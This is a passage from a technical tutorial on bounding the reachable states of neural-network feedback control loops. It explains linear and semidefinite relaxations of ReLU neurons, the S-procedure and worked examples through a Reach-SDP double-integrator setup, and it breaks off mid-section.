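# Bounding neural-network control loops with quadratic constraints, semidefinite programs and linear programs

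## Neural networks in a control loop and what a reachable-set bound guarantees

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input from the current state. Such loops now control drones, cars and legged robots, where a bad command can wreck the machine or hurt someone. Reachability analysis checks a loop before it is switched on by computing sets that provably contain every state the system can reach. One family of methods computes these sets by replacing each nonlinear piece of the network with quadratic or linear inequalities and then solving a convex optimisation problem.

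Some authors call the same thing a "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system". *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists sampling and certificate synthesis as alternatives to reachability analysis. A certificate is a function whose existence proves a property of the loop.

### The loop and its reachable sets

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state x(t) is a list of numbers, for instance positions and velocities, and it moves in discrete time steps according to

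x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c, with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The matrix A carries the state forward, B turns the control input u into a change of state, and c is a known constant term, such as the effect of gravity. The function π is a feedforward network, so it has no memory of earlier steps. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the activation function. The function f represents one full step of the loop, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)).

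A loop with one state and one neuron can show most of the ideas. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where the network outputs u(t) = −½ max(0, x(t)). A negative state stays constant, and a positive state halves at every step.

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the loop can be in at step t if it starts in a given initial set X₀. Thus R(0) = X₀ and R(t+1) = f(R(t)). For the one-neuron loop with X₀ = [−1, 1], R(1) = [−1, 0.5] and R(2) = [−1, 0.25].

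Engineers usually want to answer a reach-avoid question. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), whose method later sections apply to a double integrator, poses it with a goal set G, a horizon of N steps and an avoid set A(t) for each step. The loop passes if R(N) lies inside G and R(t) does not intersect A(t) for any t from 0 to N. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead requires only that each starting state reach the goal set at some step up to the horizon, so two starting states may arrive at different times.

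Checking the network alone does not show whether the control loop is safe. For a collision-avoidance network, a typical property to check is that it commands a turn when an intruder is dead ahead and approaching. Whether the aircraft then misses the intruder depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the network commands a second later.

### Simulation and exact computation

Simulating many runs cannot establish that a control loop is safe, because each run covers one starting state. The initial set contains infinitely many, and the unsafe ones may occupy only a small part of it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how much this can matter for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version they studied used 45 small ReLU networks in place of a large lookup table. They rounded the states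 to a grid, worked backward from near-collisions to the starting states that lead there, and replayed those starts on the unrounded system. This produced near-collisions, usually in under a minute, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

The same system was then tested by random simulation, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When the aircraft were also losing vertical separation, a batch contained 0.07 unsafe paths on average, or seven in 150 million runs. At least 93 of the 100 batches therefore contained no unsafe paths, even though the system was unsafe. For aircraft at the same altitude, the average was 17.07 per batch, but in every sampled failure the protected aircraft was flying at 452.3 feet per second or less, while the backward analysis found a failure at 881.6 feet per second.

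Another approach is to compute R(t) exactly. Over any region where each ReLU stays on or stays off, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so one could handle each on-off pattern separately. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recall that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat sides) to a finite union of polyhedra. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, and five passes through the loop allow up to 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion. Most of these never occur in practice, but no known method always avoids the exponential growth. Deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can land in a given polyhedron is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the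 Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the original proof of this and traced the difficulty to the number of ReLU neurons. In their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they add that practical networks easily meet the conditions under which the problem is hard.

Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU loop ever reaches a given set. In their proof, the plant only copies the control input into the next state. The network has three inputs and three outputs and carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the given set is therefore equivalent to the halting problem.

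That result does not apply when the horizon is fixed and the plant is linear. The exact reachable set can then be computed, but Bak and Tran note that this requires a lot of computation when the initial set is large. For nonlinear plants, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states that safety is undecidable even over a bounded time, and instead computes a sound approximation of the reachable states.

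### What a larger set proves, and what it leaves open

An over-approximation R̄(t) is a computed set that contains R(t) and may be larger. If R̄(N) lies inside the goal set, then so does R(N), and if R̄(t) does not intersect the avoid set, then neither does R(t). A method that checks R̄ in place of R is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe system as safe.

The bounds remain sound when they are computed step by step. Suppose R̄(t) contains R(t), and the method computes an R̄(t+1) that contains f(R̄(t)). Then R̄(t+1) also contains f(R(t)), which is R(t+1). So one can start from X₀ and compute each bound from the previous one, without computing the exact sets. Any states in R̄(t) that the system cannot reach at time t are also carried into the next step, as if they were reachable.

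In the one-neuron loop, a crude method is to bound the network first, finding that u lies between −0.5 and 0, and then add this interval to the interval for x. This gives R̄(1) = [−1.5, 1], while the true R(1) is [−1, 0.5]. The excess is the conservatism of the bound. It arises because adding the intervals includes combinations that never occur in the loop, such as x = −1 with u = −0.5, when the network outputs −0.5 only at x = 1.

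If the avoid set at step 1 contains all states at or above 1.2, the bound does not overlap it, and the check correctly certifies the loop as safe. If the set starts at 0.8 instead, the bound overlaps it and the check fails, although no trajectory gets past 0.5. If it starts at 0.4, the check also fails, but here the loop is unsafe, since a trajectory starting at 1 reaches 0.5. The check alone does not distinguish between these two failures.

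Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2021), in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, put this in terms of optimisation. Let J be the worst violation of the specification over all allowed inputs, so that the system is safe exactly when J ≤ 0. A complete method finds J, while an incomplete method finds an upper bound J̄ ≥ J. If J̄ ≤ 0, the system is safe, but a safe system can easily have J ≤ 0 < J̄, in which case the bound doesn't prove safety.

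After a failed check, an engineer can look for a concrete trajectory that violates the property, which would prove the property false, or compute a tighter bound. One way to tighten the bound is to partition the initial set into cells, analyse each cell separately and take the union of the results. Getting enough precision with a practical amount of computation is still an open problem. Akinwande and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call scalability the central obstacle. They report that solvers that encode the whole loop as one combinatorial problem do not handle large networks, while solvers that propagate sets forward step by step lose too much precision.

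The certificate is a theorem about the model, so it may not hold for the real machine if A or B misdescribes it. A discrete-time model also leaves out whatever happens between steps, unless the analyst enlarges the sets to allow for it. Solvers work with rounded numbers, and Bak and Tran warn that network verification algorithms can sometimes lose soundness for that reason.

### Convex relaxation, linear programs and semidefinite programs

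To build R̄(t+1), one can pick a direction a and bound the maximum of a·x(t+1) over all x(t) in R̄(t), which is how far the next state can go in that direction. Any number b at or above this maximum gives a valid constraint a·x ≤ b, which forms a flat side. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The chosen directions are called its facet directions, and each requires solving an optimisation problem.

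The optimisation is hard because the points consistent with a ReLU network do not form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Maximising a linear function over a convex region is comparatively easy because any local maximum is also the global maximum. A relaxation adds points to the region to make it convex, or easier to optimise over in some other way. Adding points cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed maximum is a valid upper bound on the original one.

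For inputs x between −1 and 1, the graph of a ReLU is flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (1, 1). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three points as its corners. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with this region, which is defined by the linear inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

A linear program (LP) optimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, and if its feasible region is a polytope, it has an optimum at a corner. In the one-neuron loop, the next state is x − y/2, which equals −1, 0 and 0.5 at the triangle's three corners. The LP bound is therefore [−1, 0.5], which is exactly the true set. Keeping the constraints linking x and y removes all the excess width of the crude bound.

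The LP bound can be loose. Suppose a network has two identical neurons, y₁ = y₂ = max(0, x), and outputs y₁ − y₂, which is always zero. The LP has a separate triangle for each neuron, so at x = 0 it can put y₁ on its triangle's upper edge, at 0.5, and y₂ on the ReLU graph, at 0. Its maximum is therefore 0.5. The difference between the relaxed optimum and the true one, here 0.5, is the relaxation gap.

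Quadratic inequalities can relate the outputs of the two neurons. For any two ReLUs, the squared difference of the outputs is at most the product of the output difference and the input difference. These two neurons share an input, so the product is zero and y₁ must equal y₂. However, constraints with squares and products need a different kind of solver. The standard approach replaces each product with a new variable, for instance x² with X. The exact condition X = x² defines a curve, which is not convex, but the region X ≥ x² above it is convex. A point lies in this region exactly when the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X) has no negative eigenvalue. With more variables, the matrix grows to include all the products. A convex problem that places this requirement on a matrix of variables is a semidefinite program, or SDP.

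According to Fazlyab and colleagues, LP relaxations are the most tractable and suit large problems best, but their bounds become loose for large input sets or large networks. They describe semidefinite relaxations as tighter but say they take more computation to solve.

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems, used quadratic constraints to represent nonlinearities and uncertain parameters long before they were applied to neural networks. In 2018 Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used semidefinite programs to certify that small changes to an image could not alter a classifier's predicted label. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas applied quadratic constraints to neural networks in 2019. In 2020 Hu and colleagues introduced Reach-SDP, to their knowledge the first method based on convex optimisation for computing reachable sets with a neural network in the feedback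 loop. In 2021 *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, by Everett, Habibi and colleagues, introduced a linear-programming counterpart.

### How to measure the looseness of a bound

Comparing methods requires a number for conservatism, and the true reachable set is usually not available to compare against. Everett and colleagues simulate many trajectories, draw the smallest axis-aligned box around the sampled states at a given step, and compute

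error = (area of the bound) / (area of the sampled box) − 1.

An error of 0 means the bound has the same area as the box, and an error of 1 means it has twice the area.

Samples can miss reachable states, so the sampled box may be smaller than the smallest box around the true set. The measured error is then too high, which makes the bound look looser than it is.

The more serious weakness is that a score near zero doesn't mean that the bound is close to the reachable set. Suppose the true set is a slanted strip with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.8, 1). Its area is 0.2, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is the unit square, with area 1. A method that returns the unit square scores 0, even though four fifths of its bound is empty. An obstacle in the top left corner would make the check fail, although the true set doesn't reach it. A method that returns the strip itself scores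 −0.8. The error is still a fair way to compare one box with another.

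## Quadratic constraints on one and two ReLU neurons, worked by hand

A semidefinite bound on a ReLU network starts from an exact description of each neuron. For real numbers x and y, y = max(0, x) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy.

The equation factors into y(y − x) = 0, so y must be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it the larger of these. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) builds its relaxation on this description, and Hu and colleagues use the same description in Reach-SDP. The inequalities are linear, so only the product equation is difficult to handle.

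### Sector bounds, slopes and pairs of neurons

The product equation is a special case of an older idea from robust control. A function φ with φ(0) = 0 lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(x) − αx)(φ(x) − βx) ≤ 0 for every x,

which means that its graph stays between the lines y = αx and y = βx. The ReLU lies in the sector [0, 1], where the condition becomes y(y − x) ≤ 0. On its own this is weak. At x = 2 it admits every y from 0 to 2, and at x = −2 every y from −2 to 0. But the graph of the ReLU runs along the edges of its sector, so the inequality can become an equation, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, point out. Keeping the inequality and adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x has the same effect. Both factors are then nonnegative, so their product can only be zero.

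A sector bound limits where the graph can be, but not how steeply it moves. A function is slope-restricted on [α, β] if the straight line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. For the ReLU these limits are again 0 and 1. Now take two neurons with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂. Both apply the same function, so (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are two points on one graph, and the slope restriction gives

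(y₁ − y₂)² ≤ (y₁ − y₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The previous section used this pairwise constraint to force two identical neurons to give the same output. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the outputs are 2 and 0, and the constraint becomes 4 ≤ 6. When the inputs have the same sign, the two sides are equal.

For exact ReLUs the pairwise constraint adds nothing. Expanding it and substituting y₁² = x₁y₁ and y₂² = x₂y₂ turns it into

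y₁(y₂ − x₂) + y₂(y₁ − x₁) ≥ 0,

and all four factors are nonnegative already. It becomes useful only after relaxation. Replacing products with new variables loses the fact that two nonnegative numbers have a nonnegative product, and the pairwise constraint restores part of that information.

### Adding constraints into one inequality

Take one neuron whose input lies in [−1, 1], which is the same as saying 1 − x² ≥ 0. The following identity holds for all numbers x and y:

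(x + 1)/2 − y = ¼(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ¼(2y − x − 1)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms it, because the terms in x², xy and y² all cancel. For an input in the interval and a ReLU output, the first term on the right is nonnegative, the second is zero, and the third is a square. The left-hand side is therefore nonnegative, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

That is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, and the proof needs no separate cases for positive and negative x.

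The weights ¼ and 1 are the multipliers. The multiplier of an inequality must be nonnegative, since a negative weight would reverse the inequality, but the multiplier of an equation can have either sign.

Control theorists call this kind of argument the S-procedure. To prove that a quadratic function g₀ is nonnegative wherever g₁, …, gₘ are all nonnegative, one looks for multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ ≥ 0 such that

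g₀ − τ₁g₁ − … − τₘgₘ

is nonnegative everywhere. For quadratics this last condition is easy to check. Any quadratic in x and y can be written as vᵀMv, where v = (1, x, y) and M is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue. In the example, what remains after subtracting the weighted constraints is ¼(2y − x − 1)². Its matrix has rows (¼, ¼, −½), (¼, ¼, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 0 and 1.5.

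The entries of M depend linearly on the multipliers, so finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program. To bound an output from above, the solver chooses b and the multipliers to minimise b, subject to the matrix for "b minus the output" having no negative eigenvalue. A solver that stops early still gives a valid bound if the b and multipliers it returns are feasible.

Fazlyab and colleagues note in their 2021 tutorial that the S-procedure is exact for a single constraint. If the implication is true, a multiplier proves it, provided some point satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. With several constraints, an implication can be true even when no multipliers prove it. A network nearly always has several constraints, because it has at least one product equation per neuron as well as the constraints on its input.

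### Replacing products with matrix entries

Raghunathan and colleagues reach their bound from the other direction, by enlarging the set of points instead of searching for a proof. Multiplying the column vector (1, x, y) by its own transpose gives a matrix with rows

(1, x, y), (x, x², xy) and (y, xy, y²).

As in the previous section, we replace the products with new variables, X for x², W for xy and Y for y². The product equation y² = xy then becomes the linear equation Y = W, and the interval constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 becomes the linear inequality X ≤ 1.

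Constraints on the matrix itself, which this section calls G, must now ensure that X, W and Y are products. A symmetric matrix is the product of a vector and its transpose exactly when it has no negative eigenvalue and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition, which is convex, and drops the rank condition, which is not.

Some of the matrices that the relaxation adds are far from any true input-output pair. Take x = 0, y = ½, X = 1 and W = Y = ½. The rows of G are then (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (½, ½, ½). Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 1.5, and G satisfies all the constraints. The relaxation therefore allows an output of ½ for an input of 0, where the ReLU returns 0.

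This matrix also shows that the multiplier proof above was the best possible at x = 0. The identity still holds when matrix entries replace the products, because the square becomes vᵀGv with v = (−1, −1, 2), which is nonnegative for any G without negative eigenvalues. Any valid set of multipliers therefore also gives an upper bound on the relaxed optimum, and that bound can't be smaller than the value of y at any feasible matrix. The multipliers above give y ≤ ½ at x = 0 and this matrix attains ½, so no choice of multipliers can give a smaller bound from the same constraints.

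Two optimisation problems related in this way are called duals. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) write out the correspondence for whole networks in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepSDP, the multiplier program of Fazlyab and colleagues, is the dual of a matrix relaxation that contains the product equations, the linear inequalities and the pairwise constraints. The two optimal values can differ, but by a condition the paper quotes, they are equal if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

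### Each neuron as a point on a sphere

A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. G has three such vectors, e, **x** and **y**, one for each row. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this geometric interpretation, and Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, developed it into a test for when the relaxation is exact.

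The top left entry of G is 1, so e has length 1. If we picture e as pointing straight up, the number x, which is the inner product of e and **x**, is the height of the vector **x**, and the output y is the height of **y**. The entry X is the squared length of **x**.

The equation Y = W says that **y**·**y** = **x**·**y**, or

**y**·(**y** − **x**) = 0.

So the line from the origin to the tip of **y** is perpendicular to the line from the tip of **y** to the tip of **x**. By Thales' theorem, the possible tips of **y** form a sphere with **x** as its diameter, so its centre is **x**/2 and its radius is half the length of **x**. The linear constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x then remove the part of the sphere below height 0 or below height x. Zhang replaces the equation with the inequality y² ≤ xy, which fills in the sphere but doesn't move its highest point.

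The highest point has a simple formula. Writing r for the length of **x**, the centre is at height x/2 and the top is r/2 above it, so

y ≤ (x + r)/2.

If G has rank one, all three vectors lie along the same line. Then r = |x|, and the bound becomes (x + |x|)/2, which is exactly max(0, x). When **x** tilts away from the vertical, r exceeds |x|, and the relaxation can overestimate the neuron's output by up to (r − |x|)/2. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that constraints which keep X small tighten the relaxation.

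What keeps r small for a single neuron is the interval constraint. An input in [l, u] satisfies (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, and replacing x² with X = r² gives r² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The largest output that the relaxation admits is therefore

y = ½(x + √((l + u)x − lu)).

On the interval [−1, 1], the square root is 1 for every x, so we get (x + 1)/2 again. The semidefinite and triangle relaxations of this neuron admit the same pairs (x, y).

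In the same picture, the two identical neurons of the previous section have output vectors on the same sphere. Without the pairwise constraint, nothing else relates the two vectors. If **x** is horizontal with length 1, one output vector can be at the top of the sphere, at height ½, and the other at the origin, at height 0. The semidefinite bound on y₁ − y₂ is therefore 0.5, no better than the linear program's. Adding the pairwise constraint forces the two vectors to coincide, which lowers the bound to 0.

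This example also has no best multipliers. A weight of 1/(4t) on the pairwise constraint proves y₁ − y₂ ≤ t for any t > 0, but no finite weight proves y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. A numerical solver would return a very small bound and a very large multiplier.

Including the constraint for every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation, because each pair needs its own multiplier and a network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 neurons. In their 2019 experiments on randomly generated networks, Fazlyab and colleagues found that leaving out pairs within a layer did not loosen the bounds, while including pairs from different layers helped a lot. Leaving out pairs within a layer can loosen the bounds for other networks, such as those with two identical neurons, which random weights are very unlikely to produce.

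### One neuron with an asymmetric interval

The tie between the two relaxations on [−1, 1] depends on the symmetry of the interval. Suppose the input lies in [−1, 4] instead, and the semidefinite relaxation uses only (x + 1)(4 − x) ≥ 0 and the three ReLU constraints. The upper edge of the triangle is the straight line from (−1, 0) to (4, 4), and the semidefinite limit is a curve through the same two points:

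- triangle: y ≤ 0.8(x + 1)
- semidefinite: y ≤ ½(x + √(3x + 4))

At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 0.8 and the semidefinite relaxation up to 1.0.

The difference carries over to an optimisation over the whole interval. The true maximum of y − 0.8x is 0.8, reached at both ends, and the triangle gives exactly this value because its upper edge has slope 0.8. For the semidefinite relaxation, the quantity to maximise is

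½√(3x + 4) − 0.3x.

Its derivative is zero when √(3x + 4) = 2.5, which gives x = 0.75 and a value of 1.25 − 0.225 = 1.025. The corresponding matrix has y = 1.625, X = 6.25 and W = Y = 4.0625. Here x² is 0.5625, less than a tenth of X.

Multipliers of 0.1 on the interval constraint and 0.4 on the product equation confirm that 1.025 is the optimum:

1.025 + 0.8x − y = 0.1(x + 1)(4 − x) + 0.4(xy − y²) + 0.1(2y − x − 2.5)².

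For a single neuron in isolation, the semidefinite relaxation with these constraints is never tighter than the triangle, because the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the neuron's graph. The upper boundary of the semidefinite relaxation meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. The gap can be large for other intervals. For an input in [−1, 100], the triangle allows outputs up to 0.99 at x = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to 5.

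### Two neurons that share a constraint

The semidefinite relaxation has the advantage when several neurons depend on the same inputs. Let (x₁, x₂) lie in the unit disc, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and let the output be y₁ + y₂, with y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂). The true maximum of the output is √2 ≈ 1.414, at x₁ = x₂ = √2/2.

In the triangle relaxation, each input ranges over [−1, 1], so each output is at most (xᵢ + 1)/2 and their sum is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. Within the disc, x₁ + x₂ is at most √2, so the bound is √2/2 + 1 ≈ 1.707. At the maximum, each triangle allows an output of 0.854 for an input of 0.707. The disc constraint is convex but not linear, so this problem is not quite a linear program. Replacing the disc with a many-sided polygon drawn around it gives a linear program with almost the same bound.

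The semidefinite relaxation gives 1.414 exactly. The proof puts a multiplier of √2/2 on the disc and √2 on each product equation:

√2 − y₁ − y₂ = (√2/2)(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + √2(x₁y₁ − y₁²) + √2(x₂y₂ − y₂²) + S,

where S is a sum of squares,

S = (√2/2)[(x₁ − y₁)² + (y₁ − √2/2)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (y₂ − √2/2)²].

We can check this by collecting the terms for one neuron. The squares contribute (√2/2)x² − √2xy + √2y² − y + √2/4, the disc contributes −(√2/2)x² + √2/4 (where √2/4 is half of its constant), and the product equation contributes √2xy − √2y². These terms sum to √2/2 − y, and adding the sums for both neurons gives the left-hand side. The proof uses neither the pairwise constraint nor the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

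This works because the spheres limit each output to at most (xᵢ + rᵢ)/2, where rᵢ is the length of the neuron's input vector. The disc constraint becomes r₁² + r₂² ≤ 1, so r₁ + r₂ is at most √2. The triangle bound uses the same formula with r₁ = r₂ = 1, as if each input could be at the edge of the disc regardless of the other.

The difference between the semidefinite and triangle bounds grows with the number of inputs. For the sum of n ReLUs with the input vector in the unit ball, the true maximum and the semidefinite bound are both √n, while the triangle bound is (n + √n)/2. At n = 100, the semidefinite bound is 10 and the triangle bound is 55.

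The semidefinite bound is not always exact. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it with the triangle bound for inputs in a square, −ε ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ ε, and the neurons y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2ε. Each neuron's input ranges over [−2ε, 2ε], so the triangles bound y₁ + y₂ by x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. In the sphere picture, the two neurons' input vectors are the sum and the difference of the same pair of vectors, each of length at most ε. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of the sum and the difference total at most 4ε², so the lengths total at most 2√2ε. The semidefinite bound is (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.414ε. Adding the pairwise constraint doesn't lower it, because the optimal vectors already satisfy that constraint.

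The same example shows how the semidefinite relaxation makes the outputs limit each other. With both inputs fixed at ε/2, the neurons receive ε and 0. The triangles allow y₁ up to 1.5ε and y₂ up to ε, in any combination. In the semidefinite relaxation, y₁ = 1.5ε requires the first neuron's input vector to have length 2ε. The vectors for x₁ and x₂ must then be identical, so their difference is zero and y₂ must be 0.

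Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that the gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds grows with the size of the network. Their network has d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons, with weights chosen at random to be −1 or +1, and its output is the sum of all the neurons. Each neuron's input could range from −d to d, so at the origin, where the neuron actually outputs 0, its triangle allows an output of d/2. The linear program's bound is therefore always at least md/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are both n, the linear bound grows like n² and the semidefinite bound no faster than n^1.5. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so the result is of little use for estimating the gap in any particular small network.

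### Adding linear cuts to the semidefinite program

Neither relaxation is tighter in every case, so combining them makes sense. A cut is an extra inequality that all true points satisfy but some relaxed points violate. The triangle's upper edge is a cut that involves only x and y, which are already entries of the matrix, so adding it requires one linear constraint per neuron.

| Quantity | True value | Triangle | Semidefinite | Semidefinite with triangle cut |
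|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest y at x = 0, interval [−1, 4] | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Maximum of y − 0.8x, interval [−1, 4] | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.025 | 0.8 |
| Maximum of y₁ + y₂, unit disc | 1.414 | 1.707 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Maximum of y₁ + y₂, square with ε = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.414 | 2.414 |

Combining the relaxations can also give a tighter bound than running each separately and keeping the smaller result. Suppose a network's output is (y − 0.8x) + (y₁ + y₂), where the first term comes from the neuron with input x in [−1, 4] and the second from the two neurons on the disc, whose inputs vary independently of x. The triangle relaxation gives 0.8 + 1.707 = 2.507, and the semidefinite relaxation gives 1.025 + 1.414 = 2.439. Adding the cut to the semidefinite relaxation gives the smaller bound for each term, for a total of 0.8 + 1.414 = 2.214, which is the true maximum.

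The 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues builds the triangle's upper edge into the quadratic constraints themselves. For an interval [l, u] that contains zero, let L = u(x − l)/(u − l) be the height of that edge at x. They describe the ReLU by three sectors:

y(y − x) = 0, y(y − L) ≤ 0 and (y − x)(y − L) ≤ 0.

For [−1, 4], where L = 0.8(x + 1), multipliers of ¼ and 1 on the two inequalities recover the cut:

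L − y = ¼y(L − y) + (y − x)(L − y) + (5/4)(L − y)².

The tutorial prefers these three constraints to the alternative of y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, on the grounds that there are fewer of them and no precision is lost. In the asymmetric example, the alternative gave a bound of 1.0 at x = 0, while the three sectors give 0.8. Both sets describe the same graph, but they are no longer equivalent once the rank condition is dropped. The choice of exact description therefore affects the bound, and later work has looked for constraint sets that give tighter bounds.

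The cut requires l and u for each neuron. In the first layer, these follow directly from the input set. In deeper layers, one has to compute them first, for instance by interval arithmetic, and loose intervals weaken the cut.

### Tanh and sigmoid

Smooth activation functions run between the edges of a sector rather than along them, so they satisfy quadratic inequalities but no product equation like the ReLU's. This loses some precision even before the rank condition is relaxed. Tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] over the whole real line, and a known input interval narrows the sector. For an interval [l, u] that contains zero, the upper slope stays 1 and the lower slope rises to the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. On [−1, 1] the lower slope is 0.762, so at x = 0.5 the sector admits outputs from 0.381 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.462. On [−2, 2] the lower slope falls to 0.482. The 2019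 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues tightens the description further by intersecting several sectors anchored at different points of the curve.

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) equals ½ at x = 0, so the sector constraint applies to y − ½ instead of y. Fazlyab and colleagues list its slope range as [0, 1], which is valid but loose because the slope never exceeds ¼. Tanh and the sigmoid also have bounded outputs, which can be expressed by another quadratic constraint, such as (1 − y)(1 + y) ≥ 0 for tanh. The pairwise constraint applies unchanged to both functions because its proof uses only the slope limits 0 and 1.

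## A double integrator bounded by semidefinite programming

Reach-SDP applies the multiplier proofs of the previous section to a whole control loop. For one step of the loop and one facet direction, it solves a semidefinite program whose constraints describe the current set of states, every neuron in the network, and the plant. Hu and colleagues first tried it on a double integrator, which we can picture as a cart on a straight track. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the network sets the acceleration u. A one-second step changes the state by

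x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + 0.5u(t) and x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t).

In the notation x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c, the matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0.5, 1), and c is zero. The position must stay between −5 and 5, and the velocity and acceleration between −1 and 1.

The network imitates a model predictive controller. At every step, such a controller solves an optimisation problem to plan the next several inputs from the current state, then applies only the first. This one planned ten steps ahead and minimised a sum of squared states and squared inputs. Hu and colleagues recorded 2,420 of its state-input pairs and used them to train a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The original controller respects the limits by design, but the network only approximates it, so a separate proof is needed that the network respects them too.

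The cart starts anywhere in the box [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25]. After six steps, its position and velocity must both be between −0.25 and 0.25, and it must stay within the limits on the way.

The crude method from the first section uses only the range of u, and it fails at the first step. If u can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a velocity of −0.25 could fall to −1.25, which is below the limit of −1. The proof has to show that u is at least −0.75 when the velocity is −0.25.

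### One vector for the whole loop

Hu and colleagues stack everything that happens in one step into a single vector,

v = (x, y¹, y², p, u, 1).

Here x is the current state, y¹ and y² are the outputs of the two hidden layers, p is an intermediate value used to enforce the actuator limits, and u is the input that reaches the plant. The vector v has 2 + 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20 entries. As in the previous section, any quadratic expression in these quantities equals vᵀMv for a symmetric matrix M, which here is 20 × 20.

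Most constraints involve only a few entries of v. A constraint on the current state, for example, has the form wᵀPw ≥ 0, with w = (x₁, x₂, 1) and a 3 × 3 matrix P. Since w = Ev for a 3 × 20 matrix E of zeros and ones, the constraint can be written as vᵀ(EᵀPE)v ≥ 0. The next state x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c is also a linear function of v, so constraints on it can be rewritten the same way.

**The current set.** Suppose the set is a polytope, given by inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. Each difference bᵢ − aᵢ·x is nonnegative inside the polytope, and so is the product of any two of them. Reach-SDP adds up these products with multipliers γᵢⱼ ≥ 0:

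vᵀM_in v = Σ γᵢⱼ (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)(bⱼ − aⱼ·x) ≥ 0.

The starting box has four sides, which give four squares and six products of different sides. One of the products is (x₁ − 2.5)(3 − x₁), the interval constraint of the previous section. Another is (x₁ − 2.5)(x₂ + 0.25), which limits the matrix entry that replaces x₁x₂ in the relaxation. The sum has no separate terms for the linear inequalities, but it doesn't need them, because

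(x₁ − 2.5)(3 − x₁) + (x₁ − 2.5)² = 0.5(x₁ − 2.5),

and this recovers x₁ ≥ 2.5.

For an ellipsoid, the set of points with ‖Cx + d‖ ≤ 1, a single multiplier μ ≥ 0 is enough:

vᵀM_in v = μ(1 − ‖Cx + d‖²) ≥ 0.

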